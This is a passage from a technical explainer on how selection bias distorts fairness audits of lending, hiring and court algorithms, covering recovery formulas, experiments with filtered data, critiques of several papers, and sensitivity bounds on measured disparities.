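which gives p = 85%. Bayes' theorem then gives the true repayment rates of 90% for group 0 and 80% for group 1. The auditor could equally start from the overall repayment rate, which the lender may publish. If the two shares were equal, the equation could not determine p, but the gap between the groups would then be zero.

In the base form, group membership also affects selection, so this calculation doesn't work. Bareinboim and Pearl's solution uses another variable that has a known population distribution and is related to selection only through group and outcome. A simple version works within one group. In the degree example, 80% of group 0's recorded positives and 20% of its recorded negatives have a degree. The same percentages apply to all of the group's positives and negatives, because selection depends only on group and outcome. If 50% of the group has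 a degree according to a census, then 0.5 = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), where p is the group's outcome rate, so p is 50%.

The auditor does not need to know what fraction of records the filter kept. But the method fails if education itself affects which records the filter keeps, as it would if loan officers favoured graduates. It also becomes imprecise if positives and negatives have similar levels of education, because a small error in the percentages then changes p a lot.

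### Weighting by the inverse of the selection probability

If the auditor does know the chance of selection, each record can stand for the people like it whom the filter removed. A record with a 40% chance of selection represents 1/0.4 = 2.5 people. For group a, the estimated outcome rate is

Σᵢ (Yᵢ / πᵢ) / Σᵢ (1 / πᵢ)

where the sums run over the group's records and πᵢ is the chance of selection for record i. Applied to the base-form example, this gives:

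| | Records | Chance of selection | Weight | People represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, positive | 400 | 80% | 1.25 | 500 |
| Group 0, negative | 200 | 40% | 2.5 | 500 |
| Group 1, positive | 400 | 80% | 1.25 | 500 |
| Group 1, negative | 400 | 80% | 1.25 | 500 |

The outcome rate is now 50% in both groups, and the false gap of 16.7 points is gone. The same weights also correct the comparison of predictions. In the degree example, they lower the model's measured approval rate for group 0 from 60% to the true 50%.

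Only the relative weights within a group matter, so it would be enough to know that the filter kept group 0's positives twice as often as its negatives. Even this ratio can be hard to find out. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of salary surveys, where nobody may know how much more often well-paid people report their earnings. A wrong ratio biases the result. If the auditor believed the filter kept 50% of group 0's negatives, the estimated rate would be 55.6%, leaving a false gap of 5.6 points.

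The probabilities are easiest to get when somebody designed the filter, as with the lender's random tenth. If selection depends only on features and group, the auditor can also estimate them by comparing the records with a list of everybody's features. Goel and colleagues describe a weighting method by Kallus and Zhou that uses this kind of unlabelled dataset. The auditor can't tell from such a list whether selection also depends on the outcome. James Heckman's two-step correction handles some cases where it does, but it assumes linear relationships and normally distributed errors.

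### Standardising to the target population

Standardisation uses the outcome rates in the records but replaces the records' mix of people with the population's:

P(Y | A) = Σₓ P(Y | X = x, A, S = 1) × P(X = x | A)

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this is correct if Y is independent of S given X and A. The auditor needs X in the selected records and the distribution of X within each group in the target population, but doesn't need outcomes for people missing from the records.

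In the university example, group 1's pass rate appeared to be 68% because well-prepared people made up 80% of those admitted but only half of the applicants. Weighting the pass rates of well-prepared and other students by their shares of the applicants gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 50%, the true rate. The correction that recovered the 16-point gap from partly filtered internship files uses the same formula, with the mediator M as X.

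Standardisation doesn't generally work if the outcome affects selection directly. In group 0's records from the degree example, 88.9% of graduates and 33.3% of non-graduates have a positive outcome. Averaging these rates over a population in which half have a degree gives 61.1%. This is closer to the truth than the unadjusted 66.7%, but correcting the share of graduates cannot remove the whole error because the filter has also distorted the rates among both graduates and non-graduates.

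Standardising can work in the downstream form, however, if X is the later event. In the earlier example of an employer's archive, 60% of group 0's records are archived. Of these, 66.7% are positive, compared with 25% of the group's other records. Standardising gives a positive rate of 0.6 × 66.7% + 0.4 × 25% = 50%, whereas the rate in the extract alone was 59.1%. A causal analysis would usually not adjust for archiving, because it happened after the outcome, but here the auditor is only measuring a rate.

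X doesn't have to include every direct cause of selection, because another variable may block the same path. Including more variables isn't always safer, because one of them may be a collider. Bareinboim and colleagues show that a single d-separation test on the graph can establish whether the auditor's variables include a suitable set. Recovery may still be possible if the test fails. *Generalized Simple Graphical Rules for Assessing Selection Bias* (2025) similarly notes that other formulas may identify a treatment effect even if a simple graphical rule fails.

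### When the filter excludes a whole category

Both corrections require positivity, meaning that every relevant kind of person has some chance of selection. The first internship example violates it because the files contain only former interns. If an auditor weighted each of group 0's 800 interns by 1.25 and each of group 1's 400 interns by 2.5, each group would again represent 1,000 people, but the job rate would still be 60% in both. No weighting of interns' records can represent the missing applicants, who all lacked internships. Standardisation also fails because it requires the missing applicants' job rate.

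If a filter barely satisfies positivity, the estimated rates can depend heavily on a few people. If it kept all former interns and 1% of the other applicants, the files would include two of those other applicants from group 0 and six from group 1. Each would have a weight of 100, so one person's outcome would change their group's estimated rate by 10 percentage points.

The remedy is to collect data on the excluded people. A group's true rate is

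P(Y | A) = P(Y | A, S = 1) × P(S = 1 | A) + P(Y | A, S = 0) × P(S = 0 | A)

and a random sample of the people with S = 0 supplies the missing rate. If the auditor contacts a random sample of applicants without internships and finds that 20% in each group got permanent jobs, the formula gives the true rates of 52% for group 0 and 36% for group 1.

For selective labels, the lender has to obtain the missing outcomes by approving some applicants it would normally reject. In the earlier lending example, the model rejected 400 people from group 0 and 600 from group 1. If the lender approved a random 100 of them from each group, about 25 and 50 would repay, which implies about 100 and 300 good applicants among all those rejected. The auditor could then recover the true approval rates among good applicants, 84% for group 0 and 53% for group 1. With only 100 loans, the repayment rate among group 1's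 rejected applicants has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the estimate of 53% could range from about 49% to 59%.

A follow-up sample can introduce a new selection problem if some people don't answer. Suppose that, among applicants without internships, those with permanent jobs are twice as likely to reply. The auditor would find a job rate of 33% instead of 20%, and the estimated gap would be 10.7 points instead of 16. Experiments with real decisions also have drawbacks. A bank loses money on bad loans, and a court may be unwilling to release defendants at random.

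In principle, a random sample of excluded people can correct for every form of selection. Whether the other two corrections work depends on the form. The table shows when they do for gaps in outcome rates and, in the last row, gaps in approval rates.

| Form of selection | Weighting | Standardisation |
|---|---|---|
| Base, A → S ← Y | Works with the chance of selection for each group and outcome | Generally fails |
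| Base, A → S ← L → Y | Works with the chance of selection for each group and value of L | Works with the distribution of L in each group |
| Mediator, partial filter | Works with the chance of selection at each value of M | Works with the distribution of M in each group |
| Mediator, only M = 1 kept | Fails | Fails |
| Downstream of the outcome, partial filter | Works with the chance of selection for each group and outcome | Works with the distribution of W in each group |
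| Downstream of the decision, only approvals kept | Fails | Fails |

The mediator rows assume that no unrecorded factor affects both selection and the outcome. If neither correction works and sampling is impossible, the auditor can at best bound the disparity.

### What past decisions leave recoverable

The standardisation formula uses the outcome rate at given features and the mix of features in each group. Goel and colleagues examine which distributions like these can be recovered when past decisions determined whose records exist.

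If an algorithm made those decisions using only features in the data, P(Y | X, A) is recoverable. If people made them, recoverability depends on what they noticed. For example, a judge might see that a defendant's family came to court, which the data don't record. P(Y | X, A) is still recoverable if family support affects reoffending only through recorded features, but not if it affects reoffending directly. This holds even if the judge also receives an algorithm's recommendation.

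If the outcome causes the features, as when skill determines test scores, the features can be a collider between the outcome and whatever the decision-maker noticed. The usual estimate of P(Y | X, A) is then wrong, even in the more favourable of the two human cases.

In all of these settings, the distribution of features among all applicants is not recoverable, because the decision depended on those features. A lender's files can therefore supply at most the first part of the formula. Goel and colleagues point out that although missing outcomes may be unavoidable, an institution can avoid missing features by improving its data collection. A lender could, for example, keep the application forms of the people it rejects.

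They also trained fairness algorithms on censored data, from which they had deleted people with low predicted chances of a favourable outcome, and tested them on complete data. On the Adult dataset, reweighing left a gap in approval rates of 7 points with complete training data and 24 points with censored training data. For the other algorithms, they compared the gap on the censored training data with the gap on the full test data. Some of these gaps differed more than tenfold, but the differences also include the effect of ordinary overfitting.

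Designers can sometimes build an algorithm that doesn't need the distributions that can no longer be recovered because of selection. For hiring in several rounds, Goel and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses only the outcome rates for candidates with given features and the candidates present in each round. It picks the candidates most likely to succeed, within a budget and a fairness constraint. On three benchmark datasets, it did about as well as an earlier algorithm that was given the full distribution of features.

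### Causal effects and experiments on selected people

Recovering the size of a gap does not establish how much of it group membership causes. In *Revisiting Sample Selection as a Threat to Internal Validity*, Rohde and Hazlett provide a graphical criterion for estimating a causal effect among the people selected. The analyst adds S to the graph, along with the unrecorded causes of the variables that group membership affects. Wherever S, or a variable that leads to S, is a collider, the analyst draws a dashed line between its causes to show that selection links them. The analyst then needs a set of recorded variables Z that

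- contains nothing on a causal path from A to Y, and no descendant of anything on one
- blocks every non-causal path between A and Y, including those along dashed lines, except paths through S.

If such a set exists and selection does not run through a mediator, the outcome rate that the selected people would have as members of group a is

Σ_z P(Y | A = a, Z = z, S = 1) × P(Z = z | S = 1)

By this criterion, selection that depends only on group membership is harmless, as it was for the gap in outcome rates. If selection also depends on a cause of the outcome, the analyst must adjust for that cause.

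An audit cannot recover the total effect from data selected on a mediator. The criterion may still allow an estimate of the direct effect at the later stage, such as any difference in how an employer treats former interns from the two groups. It does not allow one in Rohde and Hazlett's main example, because officers' unrecorded reasons for stopping someone also affect whether they use force.

An effect estimated correctly among selected people may still be wrong for the whole population. Suppose that belonging to group 1 lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points for well-prepared people and has no effect on others. If 80% of selected people are well prepared, the average effect among them is 16 points. If only half of the population is well prepared, the population average is 10 points. Rohde and Hazlett prove that extending the result to the population requires all the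 assumptions needed within the sample, additional assumptions, and population data on the variables that link selection to the outcome.

The odds ratio is again a special case. *Graphical tools for detection and control of selection bias with multiple exposures* (2024) summarises results on two kinds of selection. If selection and the outcome are associated only through something like a common cause, the selected records can identify effects among the selected people but contain no information about effects in the full population. If the outcome itself influences selection, the records can identify the causal odds ratio in the population but not effects among the selected people.

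Fawkes (2025), in *Data Quality in Causal Machine Learning with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that selection bias is almost always present in applications of fair machine learning, and that it leaves most causal effects unidentifiable from observational data alone. Experiments remove confounding, but their participants may still be unrepresentative. He, Wang and Li (2025), in *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic*, adapt standardisation to this problem. If selection is unrelated to people's potential outcomes once Z is known, then

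P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σ_z P(Y | do(A = a), Z = z, S = 1) × P(Z = z)

In one simulation by He and colleagues, researchers testing a pneumonia drug have a 70% chance of recruiting each severely ill patient and a 30% chance of recruiting each mildly ill one. The true recovery rates are 81.3% with the new drug and 60% with the standard one, but the rates among recruits are about 77% and 53%. Reweighting the results to a population in which half the patients are severely ill gives 81.6% and 61.3%. In a second simulation, the corrected estimate's error fell by about two thirds as the sample grew from 100 to 4,000 people, while the uncorrected estimate's error hardly changed.

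An auditor could use the same formula after changing the stated race on a set of job applications and sending them to recruiters. If the effect of stated race depends on experience and the set contains too many experienced applicants, the auditor can standardise the result to the distribution of experience among all applicants. He and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs the exact distribution of Z from an outside source, and accurate estimates at each value of Z even when there are few participants or many variables.

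## Experiments in which the source of the bias is known

An auditor of real records rarely knows enough about the filter to use the recovery formulas. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the filter themselves, as Pfohl and colleagues did in their simulation, and then comparing the apparent disparity with its value before filtering. A recent experiment applies this method to real employers' decisions about fictitious job applicants.

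### Fictitious applicants and real employers

Neumark, Burn and Button (2015), in *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, studied age discrimination by answering job advertisements with made-up résumés. They sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 openings for shop assistants, administrative assistants, janitors and security guards in 11 American cities, and recorded which led to a callback. The applicants were aged 29–31, 49–51 or 64–66. Callback rates were 18% lower for the middle group than for the youngest, and 35% lower for the oldest than for the youngest.

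The researchers decided who applied, whereas in ordinary hiring data people choose whether to apply. They assigned skills independently of age, so Spanish was equally common in each age group. Every application also left a record, whether or not the employer replied, so neither age nor callbacks affected S. Randomisation does not make the openings representative of all jobs, though, and the researchers chose the mix of skills.

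Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, trained two models on these data to predict callbacks, as a firm might do to automate its screening. One was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and the other was a neural network. The researchers merged the two older groups, which had a combined callback rate of 14%, compared with 19% for younger applicants.

Neither model predicted callbacks well. The two models ranked an applicant who got a callback above one who didn't about 58% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy was about 78%, lower than the 84% a model would get by always predicting no callback.

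Sariola and colleagues counted the 16% of applicants with the highest scores as recommended. The false-positive rate is the share of applicants without a callback whom the model recommends. Their fairness measure is this rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones, so a positive value means discrimination against older applicants.

### Changing the records and the labels

The experiment combines three changes to the data. The first, a common fairness method called equalising base rates, randomly deletes older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both groups have the same callback rate. With the original data, this removes about 29% of those applicants.

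The second change deals with label bias, since the employers' decisions reflect age discrimination. For each applicant, a random forest estimates how much being younger raises the chance of a callback:

τ(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, younger) − P(Y = 1 | X = x, older)

The repair algorithm takes a callback away from the younger applicant with the largest estimated effect and gives one to an older applicant who had none. It repeats this until the callback rates are equal.

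Sariola and colleagues show how much a repair can change the gap in false-positive rates. In their example, each group has 100 applicants without callbacks, and the model recommends 30 of the younger ones and 20 of the older ones, a gap of 10 points. The repair removes callbacks from 20 younger applicants, 15 of whom the model recommends, and gives callbacks to 20 older applicants, 15 of whom it also recommends. The false-positive rates become 45/120 = 37.5% for younger applicants and 5/80 = 6.25% for older ones. The gap grows to about 31 points, although the model's recommendations have not changed.

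Sariola and colleagues want to change decisions in which age was decisive. Among older applicants, this means those with the largest τ, but the printed algorithm picks those with the smallest. If the experiments followed the printed rule, the repair gave callbacks to the older applicants whom age seemed to have hurt least.

The third change reintroduces selection. Applicants who speak Spanish get more callbacks, so Sariola and colleagues randomly removed some older applicants who speak Spanish and some younger applicants who don't. At the most extreme setting, 90% of the remaining younger applicants and 10% of the remaining older ones speak Spanish.

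This is the base form, Age → S ← Spanish → Callback. The paper's only causal diagram shows age, Spanish and callbacks without a selection node, and the 2025 extended version of *The Illusion of Fairness* adds no others. There may also be an arrow from callbacks to S. Sariola and colleagues kept the callback rate among Spanish speakers constant, but purely random deletions would have raised it, because more of the remaining Spanish speakers would be young. Keeping it constant would therefore require deletions that depend partly on callbacks.

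### The measured direction of discrimination reverses

The table gives the gap in false-positive rates, in percentage points, for models trained after equalising base rates.

| Data | Model | Original test labels | Repaired test labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added selection | Random forest | −3.1 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| Spanish gap of 80 points | Random forest | −8 | 14.5 | 22.5 |
| Spanish gap of 80 points | Neural network | −11 | 27 | 38 |
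| Older applicants' callbacks deleted | Random forest | −3.8 | 13.3 | 17.1 |

With the original labels, every model in the table appears to discriminate against younger applicants, but with the repaired labels, they all appear to discriminate against older ones. One sentence in the conference paper describes the neural network's 27 points as discrimination against younger applicants, which contradicts the paper's definition.

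Without added selection, repairing the training labels as well as the test labels reduced the gap to 1.7 points and lowered the ranking measure by about one percentage point. At the largest Spanish gap, this method still favoured younger applicants.

To study stronger discrimination, Sariola and colleagues (last row of the table) deleted older applicants who had received callbacks until the gap in callback rates reached 10 points, about twice the original. This deletion is also selection, in the form A → S ← Y, and it removed roughly 40% of the older applicants with callbacks.

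The gap on the original labels barely changed, from −3.1 to −3.8 points, which fits the earlier result that this form of selection preserves a fixed model's error rates. The gap on the repaired labels rose much more, probably because the algorithm had to change more labels to make the callback rates equal.

### What the comparison leaves mixed together

The figures of −8 and 14.5 points come from two sets of labels for the same selected applicants, so the difference between them does not isolate the effect of selection. For the random forest, selection roughly tripled the disagreement between original and repaired labels, but the disagreement existed before any records were dropped. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of AI résumé screening, likewise attributes the illusion of fairness to label correction.

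The repaired labels are also a doubtful standard when the share of applicants who speak Spanish differs by age. Suppose that employers ignore age and call back 20% of applicants who speak Spanish and 12% of the others. If 900 of 1,000 younger applicants and 100 of 1,000 older ones speak Spanish, the younger group gets 192 callbacks and the older group 128. No label is wrong, but the repair would move 32 callbacks from younger to older applicants.

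Equalising base rates overcorrects on the same data. Deleting older applicants without callbacks until their callback rate is also 19.2% raises the rate to 29% for those with Spanish and 18% for those without it. A model trained on the result would therefore favour an older applicant over a younger one with the same skills.

Suppose this model recommends 16% of applicants. Among the selected applicants, it recommends all 100 older Spanish speakers and 220 younger ones. The false-positive rates are 21.8% for younger applicants and 9.2% for older ones, so the model seems to discriminate against older applicants by 12.6 points. In an unfiltered pool of the same size, where half of each group speaks Spanish, it would recommend 320 older applicants and no younger ones. The gap would be 30.5 points against younger applicants, so selection has reversed its direction even though every label is correct.

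In a summary of this research, Sariola describes making one subgroup more qualified to create what might be called "justified bias". Popular fairness methods then caused discrimination, because they equalised outcomes between groups with real differences in qualifications. Sariola seems to be describing the Spanish experiment, and the result is a reason to doubt that equal callback rates are the right target for repairing its labels.

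The real data combine this problem with actual age discrimination, so the example cannot show which figure in the table is closer to the truth. Even without the Spanish filter, the right size for the repair is uncertain. The repair treats the whole gap in callbacks as discrimination, but Neumark and colleagues found robust evidence of discrimination only against older women, and considerably less for men after correcting for potential biases in the experiment.

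Sariola and colleagues could have isolated the effect of selection by running one trained model on filtered and unfiltered test sets with the same labels. The original-label figure changed from −3.1 to −8 points, but the training data also changed, so the difference cannot be attributed to selection alone.

### Comparing filtered and complete test sets

*No evaluation without fair representation* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2026) uses four datasets from two sources, students in a Portuguese course and students at the Open University, in which men and women had similar results. The study treats these data as representing a fair world and men as the disadvantaged group. It adds one type of bias at a time and tests each model on both the biased and the original version of the same test set.

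| Type of bias | What the researchers changed | Arrows into S |
|---|---|---|
| Label bias | Lowered men's scores, which turned some passes into fails | None |
| Random selection | Removed men at random | From A |
| Self-selection | Removed men, especially those with low scores | From A and the score |
| Malicious selection | Removed men who passed and women who failed | From A and Y |

The experiment covered three learning algorithms, with and without eight methods for reducing bias. Label bias distorted accuracy and the fairness metrics that use outcomes, but not demographic parity. Each kind of selection distorted all five metrics, but the errors never grew as large as those from label bias.

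The direction of the error depended on the filter. Self-selection made the gap in approval rates look too small, because the men who remained were better qualified than men in general. Malicious selection made models look less fair to men than they were.

In theory, malicious selection should leave a fixed model's error rates correct. Consistent with this, Legast and colleagues found that their error-rate metric varied less than most of the others. Random removal should not, in theory, distort any gap between groups on average, yet they report that it affected all five metrics.

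Small samples may explain part of this. The Portuguese course had 649 students, so each of five test sets would include about 53 boys, and removing 90% of them would leave about five. The error-rate metric takes the larger of two absolute gaps, so random noise tends to raise it. Overall accuracy can also change simply because the test set contains fewer boys.

### A test meant to avoid collider bias

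The experiments so far create bias by deleting records. An auditor can also introduce bias by choosing what to hold constant, as in the earlier example of race, salary and suburb. *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias*, a 2020 preprint by Zhenlong Xu, Ziqi Xu and colleagues, proposes a test to prevent this. It is an early result, and parts of the method have problems.

In one example, a model predicts salaries from race, education and suburb. The audit covers six people, all highly educated. The model predicts a high salary for everybody in suburb A and a low one for everybody in suburb B. Two of the three white people live in A, but only one of the three Black people does.

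The model predicts a high salary for two thirds of the white people and one third of the Black people. A naive situation test changes a person's race, holds the other inputs fixed and checks whether the prediction changes. It finds no discrimination here because the prediction never changes. Xu and colleagues argue that suburb is irrelevant to pay and that holding it fixed hides the disparity.

They define fairness by the controlled direct effect, which compares outcomes after setting race to each value and fixing every other variable:

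P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1), do(X = x)) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0), do(X = x))

Their main theorem assumes that no variables have unrecorded common causes. Each term then equals the outcome rate among people with the same race and the same values of Y's other parents:

P(Y = 1 | do(A = a), do(X = x)) = P(Y = 1 | A = a, Pa(Y) = pa)

Pa(Y) means the parents of Y other than A. The proof has three steps. First, fixing a descendant of the outcome cannot change the outcome, so variables such as suburb can be ignored. Second, once the parents are fixed, fixing other earlier variables does not change the outcome either. Third, under the theorem's assumption, observing the parents' values gives the same result as setting them.

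Two corollaries relax the requirements. If some common causes are unrecorded, the result still holds as long as the auditor adjusts for every direct cause of the outcome. It also holds if the auditor adjusts for indirect causes as well, which helps when nobody is sure which causes are direct. But leaving out a direct cause can bias the audit's findings, and an employer's impression of someone at an interview may be a direct cause that isn't in any file.

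The theorem concerns actual salaries, whereas the audit concerns predictions. In a graph of the model, suburb is a parent of Ŷ because it is one of the model's inputs. For that graph, the theorem requires holding suburb fixed, as the naive test does. The naive test therefore correctly shows that this model does not use race directly. The remaining disparity comes from differences between groups in which suburbs they live in.

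### The Unbiased Situation Test

Xu and colleagues turn the theorem into an algorithm, the Unbiased Situation Test. It divides the model's inputs into causes of the outcome, B, and other variables, C, such as suburb. For each audit case, the auditor runs the model with both values of race and averages the predictions over C:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, B = b) = Σ_c P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, B = b, C = c) × P(C = c)

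The auditor flags the case if the difference between the two averages reaches a chosen threshold. The auditor needs access to the model and to population figures for C, for instance from a census, but not to the company's training data.

The weights are wrong for this purpose. To get the prediction rate for people of a given race and education, the auditor should weight each suburb by the share of those people who live there, P(C = c | A = a, B = b). In the six-person example, these weights give rates of 67% and 33%. The printed formula treats half of each group as living in each suburb, so both rates are 50% and the new test finds no discrimination either. The printed version averages the naive test's results across suburbs, so it can find a gap only if the model responds to race in at least one suburb.

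Xu and colleagues first estimated the effect with and without adjusting for the collider, using five synthetic datasets of 50,000 records each. The errors were 0.143 to 0.154 with the adjustment and 0.066 to 0.074 without it. This supports the advice not to adjust for colliders, although about half of the error remained.

They then tried the full algorithm on real records of 46,447 Black and white people from the Adult dataset, adding a simulated suburb for each person. The rule, as printed, places white people earning over $50,000 in one suburb and everyone else in the other. Adding suburb as an input raised the models' accuracy from about 81% to 90%, because suburb was assigned partly by salary, which the models predict.

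In the table, recall is the share of discriminatory cases that a test flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are discriminatory. The audit sample was 1% of the records.

| Model | Recall, naive test | Recall, new test | Precision, naive test | Precision, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 56.3% | 71.7% | 80.3% | 98.8% |
| Support vector machine | 74.1% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 81.0% |
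| Random forest | 57.7% | 65.2% | 86.9% | 98.4% |
| Neural network | 67.9% | 69.2% | 82.8% | 97.2% |

The new test did better on both measures for every model. Xu and colleagues used the recorded salaries, not the models' outputs, to decide which cases were discriminatory. If someone's recorded salary is discriminatory but the model's output for them is fair, and the test correctly finds no discrimination, the case counts as a miss. They later count these same misses as unfair cases that the model has corrected. The recall figures therefore mix failures of the test with improvements by the model.

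In another simulation, the bias comes from how cases enter the audit. People who have been treated unfairly are more likely to ask for an audit, which is the downstream form of selection bias. Xu and colleagues varied the share of discriminatory cases in the audit sample and compared their test with one that removes suburb and estimates rates from the sample itself. For the random forest, the sample-based test found about 40% of the discriminatory cases and their test found about 65%. Their test runs the model on each case separately, so the result for a case does not depend on who else asked for an audit.

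### From controlled experiments to deployed systems

An auditor can also send made-up résumés to a hiring system that is already in use. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes recent work that tested résumé screening with large language models this way and found many of the same gender and race disparities known from older hiring algorithms. Such a test shows how the system responds to a stated attribute on résumés the auditor chose, so the result does not depend on which applicants' files the employer kept.

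The gap among real applicants also depends on their skills and on which jobs they apply for, so measuring it requires real applications. HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* reports on a 2026 Stanford study of 4 million applications, which found that a hiring tool can pass an audit of its overall results while screening out Black and Asian candidates for specific roles.

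Deleting records on purpose shows how much error a known filter causes, but not how strong such a filter is in an employer's files. Few employers are likely to have an 80-point gap in Spanish between age groups. The filters in the résumé experiment and in Legast and colleagues' study also depend only on group and on the outcome or one of its causes. Neither study shows how wrong an audit would be at a firm that keeps files only on people it interviewed.

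## Sensitivity analysis: how far a measured disparity could be wrong

An auditor who cannot recover the true disparity exactly may still be able to put bounds on it. The bounds are the lowest and highest values that fit both the records and the auditor's assumptions. In a sensitivity analysis, the auditor relaxes an assumption by a stated amount and computes how far the bounds move.

### Bounds when a whole category is missing

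In the first internship example, the files contain only former interns, and 60% of those in each group got permanent jobs. Suppose the auditor learns from another source that 80% of group 0's applicants and 40% of group 1's had internships. Former interns with permanent jobs then make up 0.8 × 60% = 48% of group 0's applicants. Anywhere from none to all of the 20% without internships could also have permanent jobs, so the group's true rate lies between 48% and 68%. The same reasoning gives a range of 24% to 84% for group 1.

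The gap, here group 0 minus group 1, could therefore be anything from 48 − 84 = −36 points to 68 − 24 = +44 points. This range is 80 points wide, the sum of the two missing shares (20% and 60%), so collecting more files on interns would not narrow it.

Assumptions about the missing applicants do narrow it.

| Assumption about applicants without internships | Group 0's rate | Group 1's rate | Gap |
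|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48–68% | 24–84% | −36 to +44 |
| They get jobs at the same rate in both groups | 48–68% | 24–84% | −16 to +24 |
| They do no better than former interns | 48–60% | 24–60% | −12 to +36 |
| Both | 48–60% | 24–60% | 0 to +24 |

With both assumptions, the auditor can conclude that group 1 is not ahead, even though the files show no gap. The auditor can't test either assumption on the interns' files. The second row's assumption is also risky in an audit because it fails if the employer discriminates among applicants without internships.

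An auditor who doesn't want to commit to either can use a sensitivity parameter, a number that measures how badly an assumption fails. Let d be the largest difference, in percentage points, between the job rate of a group's missing applicants and the 60% rate in the files. The true gap then lies within 0.2d + 0.6d = 0.8d points of zero. If the auditor tolerates a gap of 5 points, the employer's pass is guaranteed to hold only if d is at most 6.25. In the example, d is 40, since 20% of the applicants without internships got jobs.

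### Bounds on the common fairness metrics

In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes and colleagues automate this kind of calculation for an auditor who has each selected person's group, outcome and prediction but not the model's features. Their selection graph replaces the features with a hidden variable that can affect the outcome, the prediction and selection. Group membership also affects selection, and the outcome may too. The sensitivity parameter is P(S = 0), the share of the population missing from the records.

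They can turn this into an optimisation problem because the observed variables take only a few values. Once the hidden variable is fixed, each observed variable is a function of its parents, and with so few values there are only finitely many such functions. If repayment depended only on group, for example, there would be four kinds of people: those who always repay, those who never repay, those who would repay only if they belonged to the first group, and those who would repay only if they belonged to the second. A causal model then amounts to a list of how common each kind of person is.

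The records and the limit on missing people restrict that list, and the fairness metric is a ratio of polynomials in its entries. A solver searches for the lists that minimize and maximize the metric. It divides the possible lists into regions and discards those that cannot contain the minimum or maximum. If it stops early, the bounds are wider than necessary but still valid.

Fawkes and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmark datasets. For each dataset, they trained logistic regression, naive Bayes and decision tree models to satisfy each of six fairness constraints separately. Demographic parity was the most robust metric. Equalised odds, which they measured as the larger of the gaps in false-positive and false-negative rates, was more fragile than either gap alone. Predictive parity, which compares outcome rates among people with the same prediction, was the most fragile on average.

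The order was not the same everywhere. Parity of positive predictions was clearly the most fragile metric on the Adult data, for instance, but on the German credit data parity of negative predictions and of false-negative rates did worse. An invented example suggests one reason. Suppose an auditor has records on 950 people and 50 more are missing, so P(S = 0) is 5%. Group 1 has 300 recorded members, of whom 30 have a positive outcome. The model approves 60 of the 300, including 18 of the 30, and its rates for group 0 are identical. If the missing 50 all belong to group 1, the true gaps could be as large as these:

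| Metric | Recorded rate, both groups | Worst case for the missing 50 | Group 1's true rate | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 60/300 = 20% | All approved | 110/350 = 31% | 11 points |
| Approval rate among positives | 18/30 = 60% | All positive and rejected | 18/80 = 23% | 38 points |
| Outcome rate among the approved | 18/60 = 30% | All positive and approved | 68/110 = 62% | 32 points |

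The approval rate changes least because its denominator is the whole group. The other two rates have denominators of 30 and 60, so the same 50 people affect them much more. Which of the two is more sensitive depends on how many people have positive outcomes and how many the model approves, which vary between datasets.

Fawkes and colleagues also examined selection bias together with errors in the recorded outcome, using a model trained on the Adult data to satisfy equalised odds. They allowed at most 5% of outcomes to be wrong and at most 5% of people to be missing. Within those limits, the upper bound on the equalised-odds gap reached the metric's maximum, so a model that looked fair on the records could in principle have been as unfair as possible. For gaps in false-positive or false-negative rates, the combined effect was roughly the sum of the two separate effects, but for predictive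 parity it was smaller.

The size of these parameters matters more than the number of affected datasets. The researchers judged that 85% of the benchmarks have selection bias based on how each dataset arose, so that figure does not measure how strong the bias is. It also does not quite match their appendix, which marks selection bias in 11 of the 12 datasets it links to a real task. The appendix treats Adult as a synthetic task and assigns it no biases, so the 5% figures for Adult illustrate the method and are not estimates for that dataset.

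### Whether worst-case bounds are too pessimistic

It is implausible that all 50 missing people would be rejected positives from one group. A critic could object that such bounds could be used to dismiss any audit, because one can always imagine a filter that could have produced the result. Fawkes and colleagues accept that an upper bound describes the worst case, but reply that auditors must then supply assumptions that fit the case, since the measured value means little without them.

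That reply seems right, because anyone who rejects the worst case already believes something about the filter. In the example, 10% of group 1's recorded members have a positive outcome. Suppose the auditor is confident that the share among its missing members is at most 30%, and states this assumption so that readers can dispute it. Then at most 15 of the 50 missing members are positives, the approval rate among positives is at least 18/45 = 40%, and the largest possible gap falls from 38 points to 20.

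Assuming a missing share of 5% is not especially pessimistic either. In the bank example, the files lacked 500 of the 1,200 applicants who would have repaid, or about 42%.

Assumptions can also narrow bounds too much. Fawkes and colleagues show this with COMPAS, a set of American court records that researchers use to predict reoffending. The records miss people who reoffended without getting caught. Assuming that everyone recorded as reoffending did reoffend still leaves a range of possible values for a model's false-negative rate. But if we also assume that, among reoffenders in the same group, getting caught is unrelated to the model's features, the range shrinks to a single value, however many offences go unrecorded. This happens because the recorded reoffenders are then like a random sample of all reoffenders in their group.

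Removing one arrow from the graph reduced the range of possible disparities to a single number. That number is wrong if the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely and the model uses features related to neighbourhood. The researchers therefore advise auditors to start with few assumptions and see which added ones most affect the result.

### Using partial knowledge of the filter

An auditor may know which variables affected selection but not how strongly. Zhu, Sabri and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling*, use that knowledge to bound the disparity. They borrow the idea of a "repair" from research on incomplete databases. A repair is any larger dataset that contains the auditor's records and agrees with the causal graph and any outside statistics. Their "consistent range" runs from the lowest to the highest disparity among all repairs.

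They don't need to construct the repairs. Let Z be a set of recorded variables that accounts for the filter, so that the model's features are unrelated to selection among people with the same group and the same Z. If the dataset records all the parents of S, they form such a set. For demographic parity, the gap then satisfies

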